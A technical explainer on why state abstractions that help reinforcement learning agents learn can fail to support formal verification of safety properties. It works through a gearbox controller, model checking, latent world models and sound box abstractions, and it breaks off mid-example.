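# Why a State Abstraction That Suits Reinforcement Learning May Not Suit Formal Verification

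## What a state abstraction is and why learning and verification both need one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behavior to collect more of it. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers who want learned controllers in cars, aircraft or robots would like to combine the two. Both usually work on a state abstraction, a simplified description of the system that maps each detailed state to a simpler abstract state, so that several detailed states may share one. How good an abstraction is depends on its use, and one that lets an agent learn well can make a verification question impossible to answer.

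*Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA technical memorandum by Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), gives a small example of software that learns when to change gear in an automatic gearbox. The software can shift up, shift down or stay in gear. It earns a large reward for reaching 30 metres per second, divided by the time taken, and small rewards for the current speed guide it towards that goal. It is penalised if the car is still below 30 metres per second after 40 seconds or if a shift would break the gearbox. Before each decision, the software receives three numbers: the road speed rounded down to a whole unit, the current gear, and the engine speed in revolutions per minute (RPM) divided by 500 and rounded down. Engine speeds of 4,000 RPM and 4,499 RPM therefore both become 8.

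One safety requirement is that the controller must not take the engine over 6,000 RPM. Shifting down makes the engine turn faster at the same road speed, by a factor that depends on the gears. Van Wesel and Goodloe list no gear ratios, so we will use 1.4 as an example.

| Engine speed before | Bin | Engine speed after shifting down | 6,000 RPM limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8 | 5,600 | kept |
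| 4,285 | 8 | 5,999 | kept |
| 4,286 | 8 | just over 6,000 | broken |
| 4,499 | 8 | about 6,300 | broken |

The bin and the action are the same in every row. Shifting down in bin 8 is safe below about 4,286 RPM and unsafe above it, so you can't determine from the bin number alone whether the downshift is safe.

Including road speed helps a little. In a fixed gear, road speed and engine speed rise together, so each whole unit of road speed corresponds to a narrower band of RPM. For example, if the engine turns at 200 RPM for every metre per second, a road speed of 21 covers 4,200 to just under 4,400 RPM, and a downshift ends anywhere between 5,880 and almost 6,160. The collision remains because, however fine the grid, some cell will straddle 4,286 RPM unless a boundary falls exactly on that value. Sensor error adds to the problem. Van Wesel and Goodloe assume readings accurate to within 5%,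 so a reading of 4,200 RPM fits any true engine speed from 4,000 to about 4,420.

The rounding does not affect other requirements on the list. The controller must not shift down in first gear or up in fifth, and the software receives the gear number unrounded. A ban on two shifts in immediate succession faces a different obstacle because the state does not record the previous action. Whether an abstraction is good for verification therefore depends on the property being verified, since the same abstraction can work for one property and be useless for another.

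### States, policies and value

The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Rounding can break that condition. An engine that has just risen into bin 8 from bin 7 is probably near 4,000 RPM, while one that has just dropped into it from bin 9 is probably near 4,499. So the engine's past carries information about whether a downshift is safe, even when we know the engine is in bin 8.

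A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. It may be deterministic, or it may assign a probability to each action. To compare policies one needs a score, and Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, use the standard one: the value of a state under a policy is the expected sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the coming steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state.

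The gearbox software uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. The entry is an estimate of the value of taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α[r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the best action a′ in the next state. The software usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one to explore.

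Reinforcement learners abstract because experience is scarce, and merging states lets them apply what they learn in one state to others, which is called generalization. With road speeds from 0 to 30, engine speeds from 1,000 to 6,000 RPM and five gears, the rounded table has 31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 cells, each with three entries. Recording engine speed to the nearest RPM and road speed to the nearest hundredth of a metre per second would increase that to about 75 million cells. The car would have to pass through nearly all of them, most of them many times, before the table was useful. With the rounded table, a downshift at 4,137 RPM also updates the estimate for 4,250 RPM.

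Larger problems require a state abstraction. Landers and Doryab put the number of states in computer Go at about 10¹⁷⁰, and most robots have continuous states, which no table can list. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Part of the network, the encoder, compresses a high-dimensional observation, such as a camera image, into a short vector of numbers called the latent. The encoder is also a state abstraction, but nobody wrote it down. An engineer can point to the gearbox abstraction's boundary at 4,500 RPM, but finding out which observations an encoder groups together is itself a research problem.

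Reinforcement learning can work despite the collision in bin 8. The learner's entry for downshifting there settles near an average over the engine speeds at which the car shifted. If those speeds are spread evenly across the bin, about 43% of the downshifts break the limit, and the resulting penalties teach the software to stay in gear, which loses a little acceleration. If nearly all the downshifts happened near 4,000 RPM, the software receives few penalties and learns to shift down. Either policy may earn close to the highest reward that its training conditions allowed.

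### Labels, temporal logic and model checking

A requirement such as the 6,000 RPM limit does not involve an average. Stating it formally starts with labels, which are basic yes-or-no statements about a state (logicians call them atomic propositions). For the gearbox, the label *overrev* is true in every state whose engine speed is above 6,000 RPM.

Temporal logic then builds statements about behavior over time out of labels. Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, in *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics*, use a version with probabilities, probabilistic computation tree logic or PCTL. It joins labels with "and" and "not", and it has operators for what happens along a run of the system: X for "in the next state", U for "until", and U with a number attached for "until, within that many steps". A probability bound goes around the outside. For example:

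P≤0.00001 [ true U *overrev* ]

The formula means that, starting from this state, the probability that the engine ever goes above 6,000 RPM is at most one in 100,000. The "true" on the left of U puts no condition on the steps before the bad state, so the expression in brackets means "eventually *overrev*".

Van Wesel and Goodloe propose the same bound, 10⁻⁵, for a probabilistic form of their requirement, but they give no time span for it. Writing the requirement in PCTL means choosing one. With X in place of "true U", the formula limits the risk of a single step. A controller with a 10⁻⁵ risk at each of 1,000 shifts has about a 1% chance of over-revving the engine at least once.

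Model checking is the automatic, exhaustive check that a model satisfies a temporal logic formula. Fixing a policy in an MDP removes the choice of actions and leaves a Markov chain, which is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. To check the formula above, a model checker computes, for every state, the probability p of ever reaching a bad state. This probability is 1 in a bad state and 0 in a state from which no path leads to a bad one. In every other state, it is the average of the successors' probabilities, weighted by how likely each successor is.

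*A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, by Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An object moves between two places, staying or switching with equal chance at each step, and a robot that tries to catch it moves in the same way. A catch in place 2 is dangerous. If the two start apart, one step has four equally likely outcomes: a catch in place 1, a catch in place 2, and two ways of still being apart. The probability p of a dangerous catch therefore satisfies p = ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × p, which gives p = ½. If that risk is too high, the policy can be changed so that the robot stays in place 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. The risk then falls to 1/3 when the robot starts in place 1 and to 4/9 when it starts in place 2.

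A model checker sets up one such equation for every state and solves them all. The result is therefore a proof about the model, but the computation required depends mainly on the number of states. The same team tested their method on a robot that crosses a square grid while avoiding fatal cells. On a 48 by 48 grid, the model had 2,305 states, and model checking took 0.76 seconds in total over the run. At 256 by 256, it had 65,537 states and took 129 seconds. At 512 by 512, with 262,145 states, the run hit its 45-minute limit, and the team could complete it only by calling the model checker after every 20 changes to the policy instead of after each one.

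That grid has two coordinates. A robot arm with six, each cut into 10 intervals, has a million states, and cutting each interval in half multiplies the count by 64. Model checkers have to cover every state, so they need abstraction as badly as learners do, even though scarce experience isn't their problem. Richer formulas can make the model larger still. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe how a checker for linear temporal logic combines the system with an automaton that tracks the formula, and the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original. Most of the methods they cover work on some abstraction of the loop between policy and environment, and they advise readers to find out what each abstraction preserves before trusting its guarantee.

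Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella write the two aims as a single problem: find a policy of the highest value whose Markov chain also satisfies a given PCTL formula. This natural formulation assumes that one set of states will suit both aims. In the gearbox, that assumption nearly holds for the label because 6,000 RPM is a bin boundary, so only an engine at exactly 6,000 RPM gets the wrong label. The assumption fails for the transitions, because a verifier can identify the forbidden bins but has no sound way to determine whether a downshift from bin 8 leads into one.

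### Where the transition probabilities come from

Some requirements can be checked without transitions. To check that the gearbox never shifts down in first gear, one looks at every cell with gear 1 in the finished table and confirms that the chosen action is not a downshift. Van Wesel and Goodloe call these requirements state-to-action mappings and distinguish them from action sequences, which play out over several steps. The 6,000 RPM limit falls in the second group, because a violation shows up only in the state after the shift. Marzari and colleagues similarly distinguish step-wise verification, which examines single decisions and has more mature tools, from multi-step verification, which follows whole trajectories and requires much more computation.

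Checking sequences of states requires a model of the environment. Van Wesel and Goodloe argue that a policy gives the action in each state, but without a model any action could lead to any state, so no sequence can be ruled out. Basic Q-learning does not supply this model, because its table stores values but not successor states. One remedy they suggest is to learn a model alongside the policy, by recording which state followed which, and to check that model. They add that this relies heavily on the training environment being representative of the one in which the controller will work.

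In bin 8, the estimated probability that a downshift over-revs the engine depends heavily on the training data, because it is the fraction of recorded downshifts there that did so. If the car shifted at speeds spread evenly over the bin, the estimate is about 43%. If the training runs were gentle and no downshift in that bin happened above 4,250 RPM, it is zero. Both figures reflect where in the bin the car happened to be, which the abstraction discards, rather than a property of the gearbox. A model checker given the second figure would correctly find no risk in that transition of the model. But in a car whose driver works the engine harder, the same controller will shift down at 4,400 RPM and take the engine to 6,160. A verifier can avoid the problem by keeping both outcomes as possibilities and assuming the worse one, which is the basic idea behind a sound abstraction.

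The same thing can happen at a larger scale. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes a delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. It then picks out a rarely used shortcut as a quick way to its reward. Its world model, a learned model of what follows from each action, predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contained none of the forklift traffic there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified.

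### How roboticists came to the question

At least as early as 2013, researchers asked which abstraction to use when they also have to verify the result. In November of that year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium called *How should intelligence be abstracted in AI research*, whose organizers thought that the choice of abstraction strongly shapes how researchers frame a problem. Shashank Pathak, Luca Pulina, Giorgio Metta and Armando Tacchella contributed the paper "How to Abstract Intelligence? (If Verification Is in Order)".

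The same four came to it from practical work with the iCub, a humanoid robot, in *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013). The robot had to reach for objects close to obstacles without hitting the obstacles too often. It learned in a simulator so that trial and error would break nothing. The team then analyzed the policy with probabilistic model checking, found the behaviors that could lead to collisions, and corrected them automatically. They reported that the corrections were highly effective in bounding the probability of unsafe behavior.

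The air hockey example in *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*, by Pathak, Metta and colleagues, shows most clearly how a learned policy becomes a model that can be checked. A simulated arm defends a goal, and both its states and its actions are discrete. Its policy chooses actions at random, giving each a nonzero probability that increases with its estimated value. The team ran the policy in the simulator, recorded which states followed, and used those observations to set the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. Two model checkers, PRISM and MRMC, then computed the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Where that probability was too high, a third tool, COMICS, listed paths that led to unsafe states, and a repair procedure changed the value estimates along those paths and started the check again.

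A random policy of this kind also explains the choice of PCTL. Pathak, Pulina and colleagues note in *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning* that tuning the rewards lowers the chance of an unsafe action only up to a point. We can't prove that the policy will never take such an action, but we can still try to prove a bound on the probability that it will.

All of this depends on the discretization. For the iCub, the team designed it by hand, with a low-level motion controller modelled on human arm movements, and the learner and the model checker then used the same discrete states. This avoided a conflict between two abstractions, but it required people to design one that suited both. The gearbox problem remained. The check covers the chain, and if one discrete state includes both an arm position that clears the obstacle and one that hits it, the chain contains only the mixture that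 the simulator happened to produce. Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014) acknowledge a limit of this kind in *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, where they say the method works "under certain restrictions on state-space".

The four researchers saw two alternatives when nobody can design the states by hand, and both had drawbacks. A very fine grid makes the number of states explode. A function that generalizes smoothly over a continuous space can be learned well from few observations, but it leaves no discrete states for a model checker to work through, so the ability to reason about behavior over time is lost too. Thirteen years later, Delgrange describes much the same conflict between learning that scales without guarantees and formal synthesis that needs an explicit, finite model.

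As a compromise, Pathak and colleagues favored the U-tree, a learning method that starts with coarse states and splits them when the agent's experience gives statistical grounds to do so. They expected its states to be easier to verify than a smooth function, though they reported no experiment with U-trees. A U-tree that tests for differences in reward will split bin 8 at 4,286 RPM only if the reward differs between a safe downshift and one that over-revs the engine.

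## What a representation built for learning keeps and discards

The U-tree is one of many rules for deciding which states an agent may treat as the same. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts such rules into five kinds, from the finest, which merges the fewest states, to the coarsest. Their definitions use Qπ(s, a), the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on, and Q*(s, a), the same quantity under an optimal policy. Q-learning estimates Q*.

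| What the abstraction preserves | Two states may merge if they have | What the agent may forget |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the same reward and the same probability of reaching each abstract state, for every action | a counter that never affects any reward |
| Values of all policies | the same Qπ(s, a) for every policy and action | whether a payoff of 5 is certain or an even chance of 10 or 0 |
| Optimal values | the same Q*(s, a) for every action | what a mistake would cost later on |
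| Best action and its value | the same best action, with the same Q* | how bad the other actions are |
| Best action | the same best action | how much the state is worth |

Because a value is an expectation, a state that always leads to an ending worth 5 has the same value under every policy as a state that leads to endings worth 10 or 0 with equal chance. The model condition separates them because their next states differ. Optimal values can also hide a difference between states. If two corridors lead to rooms with identical exits, but one room also has a pit, walking forward has the same Q* in both corridors because an agent that acts optimally afterwards never steps into the pit. The rooms themselves stay separate because Q* also includes the value of stepping into the pit as the next action.

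*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes a grid world in which each state has four variables: the coordinates X and Y, a color and a counter. The agent can raise the counter for a penalty of 1, with no other effect, or raise the color for a penalty that grows with the current color. An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action must keep X, Y and the color, because the color determines the penalty for raising it, even though the agent should never do so. Only X and Y are needed to preserve the best action and its value, and only X to preserve the best action alone. If the color and the counter can each take d values, dropping the counter reduces the number of states from the order of d² to the order of d, and dropping the color as well reduces it to a constant, which gives a learner good reason to choose a coarse abstraction.

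The coarsest kind discards too much even for learning. Suppose two states have the same best action, but one is worth 10 and the other 0. If they are merged, the agent will value both at about 5, and at an earlier fork it will choose a route worth 6 over the one that leads to the state worth 10. With the other four kinds, an optimal policy for the abstract MDP is also optimal in the original. Q-learning also finds an optimal policy with those four, although under "best action and its value" its value estimates may never converge unless the agent's behavior stays fixed. Walsh and colleagues place McCallum's "utile distinction", the idea behind the U-tree, in that category.

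The model condition is closely related to bisimulation, which matches states whose rewards agree and whose transitions lead to matching states with equal probability. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, treat the two as the same. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* argues instead that the model condition implies bisimulation but not the reverse, and that bisimulation therefore permits coarser merging.

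### How much an approximate merge can cost

Exact equality is rare in practice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, let states merge when their optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. They prove that, in every state s,

V*(s) − Vφ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V*(s) is the value of s under an optimal policy. Vφ(s) is the value of s when the agent follows the abstract MDP's optimal policy in the original MDP. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with discount factor γ no state can have a value above 1/(1 − γ).

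In the proof, merging states shifts each Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ). Choosing an action means comparing two shifted values, so the choice can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent can make a choice that bad at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to as much as 2ε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9)² = 2, and the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is useless because it rises to 200, while the highest possible value is 100. In general, the bound is useful only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2.

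Abel and colleagues also prove a bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities. It replaces 1/(1 − γ)² with (1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where N is the number of original states. For N = 1,705, the size of the gearbox table, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 30,000, again against a maximum of 10. The finer criterion has the much weaker guarantee because small errors in the transition probabilities can add up over many states.

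Because ε is a difference in expected return, it also limits how much merged states can differ in risk, but only loosely. In the first example, an accident that wipes out all future reward reduces the return by at most 10. An action with no risk and one with a 1 in 1,000 risk of such an accident differ by at most 0.01 in expected return, so this difference alone would not prevent two states from being merged. By comparison, the proposed limit on the risk of over-revving the gearbox engine was 1 in 100,000.

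### When merged states need a memory

Merging can also break the Markov property, as it did for the engine speeds in bin 8. Starre and colleagues describe the result as a partially observable problem, in which the agent sees the abstract state but cannot tell which detailed state it is in. Treating such a problem as an ordinary MDP can produce policies that are far from optimal.

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four states and two actions. Two of the states share an abstract state B, and another is alone in A. If the agent has been acting at random, action a₀ leads from B to A half the time. But if the agent has just come from A by action a₁, a₀ takes it back to A every time. The original system is deterministic, but merging the two states makes it look random. Remembering a fixed number of steps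 doesn't solve this, because the agent can repeat a₁ and stay in B. After N repetitions, it has to remember N + 1 steps back to know which of the two states it is in.

Allen and colleagues prove that two conditions together are enough to keep an abstraction Markov. With x and x′ for consecutive detailed states, and z and z′ for their abstract states, the conditions are:

I(a | z′, z) = I(a | x′, x)

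P(z′ | z) / P(z′) = P(x′ | z) / P(x′)

I is the inverse model, which gives the probability that action a produced a given transition. The first equation requires this probability to be the same whether it is computed from the abstract states or the detailed ones. The second, rearranged, means that once we know z′, also knowing z doesn't help us determine which x′ the system is in. The gearbox violates the second equation because knowing the previous bin helps us estimate the engine speed within bin 8. The inverse condition is not enough by itself. In the four-state example, we can identify the action from every transition, with or without the merge, but the abstraction still isn't Markov.

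Training an encoder this way uses two other networks, one that predicts the action from two consecutive latents and one that distinguishes real consecutive pairs from shuffled ones. Neither network is trained on rewards. On noisy images of a 6 by 6 grid, an agent that used the encoder learned as well as one that received the true coordinates, although an encoder trained with only the action-predicting network did about as well. On a set of simulated control tasks, adding both networks' losses to a strong image-based method sped up learning on four tasks and slowed it on one.

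The Markov property limits only what the history can add to the current abstract state. A Markov abstraction may therefore merge safe and unsafe states if they always occur in the same proportions, regardless of the history.

### What each training objective lets an encoder drop

A neural encoder learns by lowering a training loss, so it can drop anything the loss does not depend on. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) connects the common losses to the older hierarchy. A latent that can predict the reward and the next observation can also predict the reward and the next latent. A latent that can predict the reward and the next latent is enough to predict the optimal values, but neither implication holds in reverse.

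DreamerV3, a widely used agent with a world model, learns partly by reconstructing its observations. The reconstruction is imperfect, and its loss adds up errors over pixels. In a 64 by 64 image, an obstacle that covers four pixels makes up about 0.1% of the picture, so leaving it out barely increases the loss. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI*, a 2025 survey, calls this problem "object vanishing". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists thin obstacles and the contact between a gripper and an object among the details that are small in an image but decisive for control. The same loss also encourages the latent representation to keep visual clutter, as *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) points out.

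A model can instead predict the next latent rather than the next pixels. The encoder then supplies both the input and the target, and it can bring the loss to zero by mapping every observation to the same constant. According to *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), this failure, called representation collapse, makes prediction trivial and the model useless. Developers therefore add a loss term that keeps the latents spread out. One such term, SIGReg, pushes their distribution toward a standard Gaussian. But as *MotionJEPA* (2026) notes, preventing complete collapse does not ensure that the latent keeps everything a task needs. An encoder can still drop any feature that doesn't help predict the features it keeps.

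Other systems predict reward and value. MuZero, a planning agent, has no loss on its prediction of the next latent state, while TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 include one. When reward and value are the only targets, the encoder can discard anything that never affects the return. It can still do so when next-latent prediction is added, because the model only has to predict what the encoder has kept. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a latent state sufficient for the task may omit safety-relevant facts or alternative outcomes.

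### Losing the direction in which a system falls

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise result on what next-latent prediction can lose. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by next-latent prediction. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small deviation grows at every step unless a controller corrects it, like the lean of an upright pole.

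The smallest example has one unstable and one stable mode. Without control, a deviation along the unstable mode grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, and one along the stable mode shrinks by a factor of 0.85. The training runs start with typical deviations of 0.01 in the unstable direction and 0.3 in the stable one, because a policy that avoids failure rarely produces large unstable deviations. After 20 steps without control, the unstable deviation has grown from 0.01 to 0.87, and the stable one has shrunk from 0.3 to about 0.01.

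An encoder that outputs only the stable coordinate s can minimize both terms of the loss, even though its latent contains nothing about the mode that makes the system fail. The next value of s is s′ = 0.85s + 0.6a, where a is the action, so a linear predictor makes no error. If s has a Gaussian distribution, rescaling it to unit variance also satisfies SIGReg. Toso and colleagues prove more generally that, for some unstable systems and training distributions, an encoder that discards every unstable mode minimizes the whole objective.

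No controller that uses only such a latent can stabilize the system. If two copies of the system start 0.01 apart along the unstable mode and are otherwise identical, their latents are the same, so they receive the same actions. The gap between them grows by a factor of 1.25 per step whatever the actions are, and after 20 steps at least one copy is more than 0.4 from its balance point.

The proposed remedy is an extra loss called endpoint inverse dynamics, which trains a decoder to reconstruct all the actions in a window of H steps from the latents at the window's start and end. If the latent missed a direction in which the actions can push the system, two different action sequences would lead to the same pair of latents, and the decoder could not tell them apart. For linear systems and sufficiently varied actions, perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees that the encoder keeps every direction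 the actions can reach within H steps. But perfect reconstruction requires the latent and the state each to have at least as many dimensions as there are action values to recover, so in practice the loss encourages the encoder to keep these directions without guaranteeing that it will.

The team tested the idea on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The encoder received images together with the cart's physical state. The team derived a linear feedback controller from each trained model and ran it for ten trials of 300 steps. The controller succeeded in 0% of trials when the model was trained with next-latent prediction and SIGReg, and in 100% when endpoint inverse dynamics replaced SIGReg.

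Those figures make the loss of information look larger than it was. The team balanced the pole in 90% to 100% of trials by using the SIGReg model to search over action sequences and replan repeatedly, so the model had kept enough information for that method. But it did not accurately represent the dynamics close to the balance point. Although the proof shows that the objective permits a total loss of the unstable modes, the loss in the experiment was partial and mattered for one type of controller.

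Planning with SIGReg-trained models also failed on a simulated two-legged walker. These models moved it forward by 0.06 to 0.66 metres on average, compared with 9.15 metres for endpoint inverse dynamics and 14.43 for a planner that used the true simulator. In a maze task with no unstable modes, the SIGReg model did about as well as the others under two of the three controllers and somewhat worse under the third, linear feedback.

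Inverse-dynamics training preserves information about what the agent's actions can influence. The forklifts in Delgrange's warehouse move whether or not the robot does, so representing them does little to help an encoder recover the robot's actions. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses an inverse-dynamics loss to divide the latent into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, which at least reserves space for things like the forklifts. Inverse-dynamics training also needs recorded actions, which ordinary video lacks.

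### High reward from an inaccurate model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* that developers cannot rely on the reward to reveal a missing feature, because the omission does not always hurt performance. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and a JEPA called LeWM on three simple simulated tasks, using either the true physical state or images as input. They compared the latents each model predicted several steps ahead with the latents its encoder produced from the actual inputs at those steps. They call the agreement latent rollout consistency, and a perfect model scores 100%.

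On the cart-pole task, TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps was 97.4% when it learned from the physical state and 29.6% when it learned from images. Much of the gap arose because a single image does not show velocity. Giving the image-based model the true velocities raised its consistency to 80.8% but hardly changed its reward. A version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks showed no significant correlation between reward and consistency across those tasks.

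The networks that estimate reward and value, and the one that proposes actions, compensated for the inaccurate dynamics. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these networks and planned with the latent dynamics alone, the image-based models' reward dropped sharply on two of the three tasks. A verifier has to rely on the dynamics, so it can't benefit from that compensation.

A model can also predict the final state correctly but omit what happens before it. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) reports a 64-step prediction of a robot moving an object to a basket. After the model was retrained on latents alone, the object vanished from the prediction between steps 28 and 40 and reappeared only in the basket. Checking a requirement that the robot never drop the object depends on knowing where the object is while it is missing from the prediction.

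Some omissions come from averaging. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) shows that the usual squared-error loss trains a model to predict the mean of the possible next latents. If a pedestrian is equally likely to step left or right, the prediction with the lowest error puts them in the middle, where they will not be. In the paper's simple linear example, the squared error grows from 0.998 after one step to 5.10 after sixteen when these predictions are repeated.

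These criteria all concern expected return or average prediction, not forbidden states. A hazard can affect the abstraction through the reward, where its probability and the discount factor scale down its penalty, or through the training data, where its weight depends on how often it occurs. If one transition in 10,000 is dangerous and all errors are of similar size, the dangerous transitions contribute about 0.01% of the prediction loss. If a hazard appears in neither the reward nor the training data, the abstraction can discard it, like the counter in Walsh and colleagues' grid. All five kinds of abstraction allow the agent to forget the counter, even if the safety requirement limits how high it may go.

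## What a model checker requires of a representation

Model checking requires three things of a state abstraction, none of which depends on reward. Every label in the safety property must have a definite truth value in each abstract state, or at least a value that treats a possibly unsafe state as unsafe. The abstract transitions must cover everything the real system can do. The abstract model must also be finite, or belong to a mathematical theory in which a solver can decide whether the property holds.

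### Labels, transitions and size

In the gearbox, bin 12 starts at exactly 6,000 RPM, the highest speed allowed, so *overrev* is false at the bin's lower edge and true above it. The usual remedy is to label an abstract state dangerous if it contains even one dangerous state. This mislabels a few safe states but never misses a dangerous one. Goals need the opposite rule, so an abstract state counts as a goal only if every state in it is a goal state. *Specification-Guided Safe Learning for Robotic Systems* instead assigns each label to a whole rectangular region, which works if an engineer draws the regions along the labels' boundaries.

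To state the demand on transitions, write ŝ for an abstract state, understood as a set of detailed states. E(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, and Ê(ŝ, a) is the abstract state that follows ŝ. The covering condition is then:

E(s, a) ∈ Ê(ŝ, a) for every state s in ŝ and every action a

A downshift from bin 8 takes the engine to somewhere between 5,600 and about 6,300 RPM, so Ê has to cover that whole range, which spans bins 11 and 12. How often the training runs visited each part of bin 8 doesn't affect this requirement.

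A model checker can check a finite model state by state. It can also check some infinite models, because a solver can determine, for example, whether any engine speed between 4,000 and 4,499 exceeds 6,000 when multiplied by 1.4, without listing the speeds. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) are common tools for this, and both can handle neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is a choice between two linear pieces. A network with 128 such units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of pieces, and the solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

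A latent vector meets none of these requirements by default. The usual training losses don't tie a label such as *overrev* to a region of latent space. The fiber of a latent, the set of real states that the encoder maps to it, may contain both safe and unsafe states. Toso and colleagues' encoder that kept only the stable coordinate is an extreme case. Training a classifier to read the label from the latent doesn't solve this, because the classifier assigns the same label to every state in the fiber.

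The transitions of a latent world model also typically do not meet the covering condition. The condition requires a set that contains the outcome for every real state in the fiber, but the model usually predicts one next latent or a distribution fitted to its training data. The partition would also be very large, since splitting each coordinate of a 100-dimensional latent in half gives about 10³⁰ cells. A solver could analyze the latent dynamics network directly, but the proof would be about the network's predictions and would apply to the robot only if the prediction error were also bounded.

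### Soundness and false alarms

An abstraction that meets the requirements on labels and transitions is sound. Every run of the real system has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if no abstract run reaches a dangerous state, no real run does either. An abstract run that reaches a dangerous state does not prove that a real run can, because the abstract model may contain runs that the real system cannot produce.

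Suppose the engine always enters bin 8 from below and the controller always shifts down before the engine passes 4,200 RPM. The abstract model has a step from bin 7 to bin 8 and a step from bin 8 to the forbidden bin 12. Each step is possible at some engine speed, but under this controller the engine never takes both in a row. A model checker would falsely report the two-step path as a violation.

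*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the standard response, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The verifier tries to reproduce the reported violation in the original system. If it succeeds, the fault is real. Otherwise, it refines the abstraction to remove that violation and checks again. The paper merges neurons instead of states, but the loop is the same. In the gearbox, splitting bin 8 in half at 4,250 RPM is enough to remove the violation. Downshifting from the lower half leads to at most about 5,950 RPM, and the controller never downshifts from the upper half.

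Policies with memory are especially prone to false alarms. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from step to step, and only some hidden states can arise from a real history. Marzari and colleagues point out that standard methods cannot identify these states, so the methods also include hidden states that no history produces and may report violations there. A latent world model with recurrent memory would have the same problem.

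An abstraction is easy to make sound if false alarms are acceptable. A single abstract state that contains every real state, is labeled "dangerous" and leads only to itself satisfies all three demands, but it can't be used to prove any system safe. It is harder to make a sound abstraction that is precise enough to prove something and small enough to check.

### Checking a trained policy with boxes

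In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) meet the three demands for a trained neural policy. They ask how likely the system is to reach a failure state within k steps. Their method, MOSAIC, takes the policy network, a known deterministic model of the environment, and a fault model, which gives the probability that the hardware carries out something other than the chosen action. In their experiments, every action was "sticky", meaning that it ran twice in one time step with probability 0.2.

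The abstract states are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. A box may contain states in which the policy chooses different actions, so the method first cuts it into sub-boxes with one action each. For a given action, it adds a layer to the policy network, and the output of this layer is negative exactly where the policy chooses that action. It computes bounds on this output over the box. If both bounds are negative, the policy takes the action everywhere in the box, and if both are positive, it takes it nowhere. If the bounds lie on either side of zero, the method halves the box along its longest side and checks each half.

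For each sub-box and each possible fault, interval arithmetic then gives a new box that contains every successor, as the covering condition requires. A new box that contains any failure state gets the label *fail*, and the method does not explore it further. The result is an MDP in which each choice stands for one sub-box, not a decision by the agent, because the model does not record which sub-box the real state is in. The model checker selects the choice with the highest probability of failure.

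For the gearbox example, we assume that the downshift is sticky and that every downshift multiplies engine speed by 1.4. We consider a box of engine speeds from 3,000 to 3,500 RPM and look one step ahead. The policy shifts down below 3,200 RPM and otherwise stays in gear, which leaves the speed unchanged.

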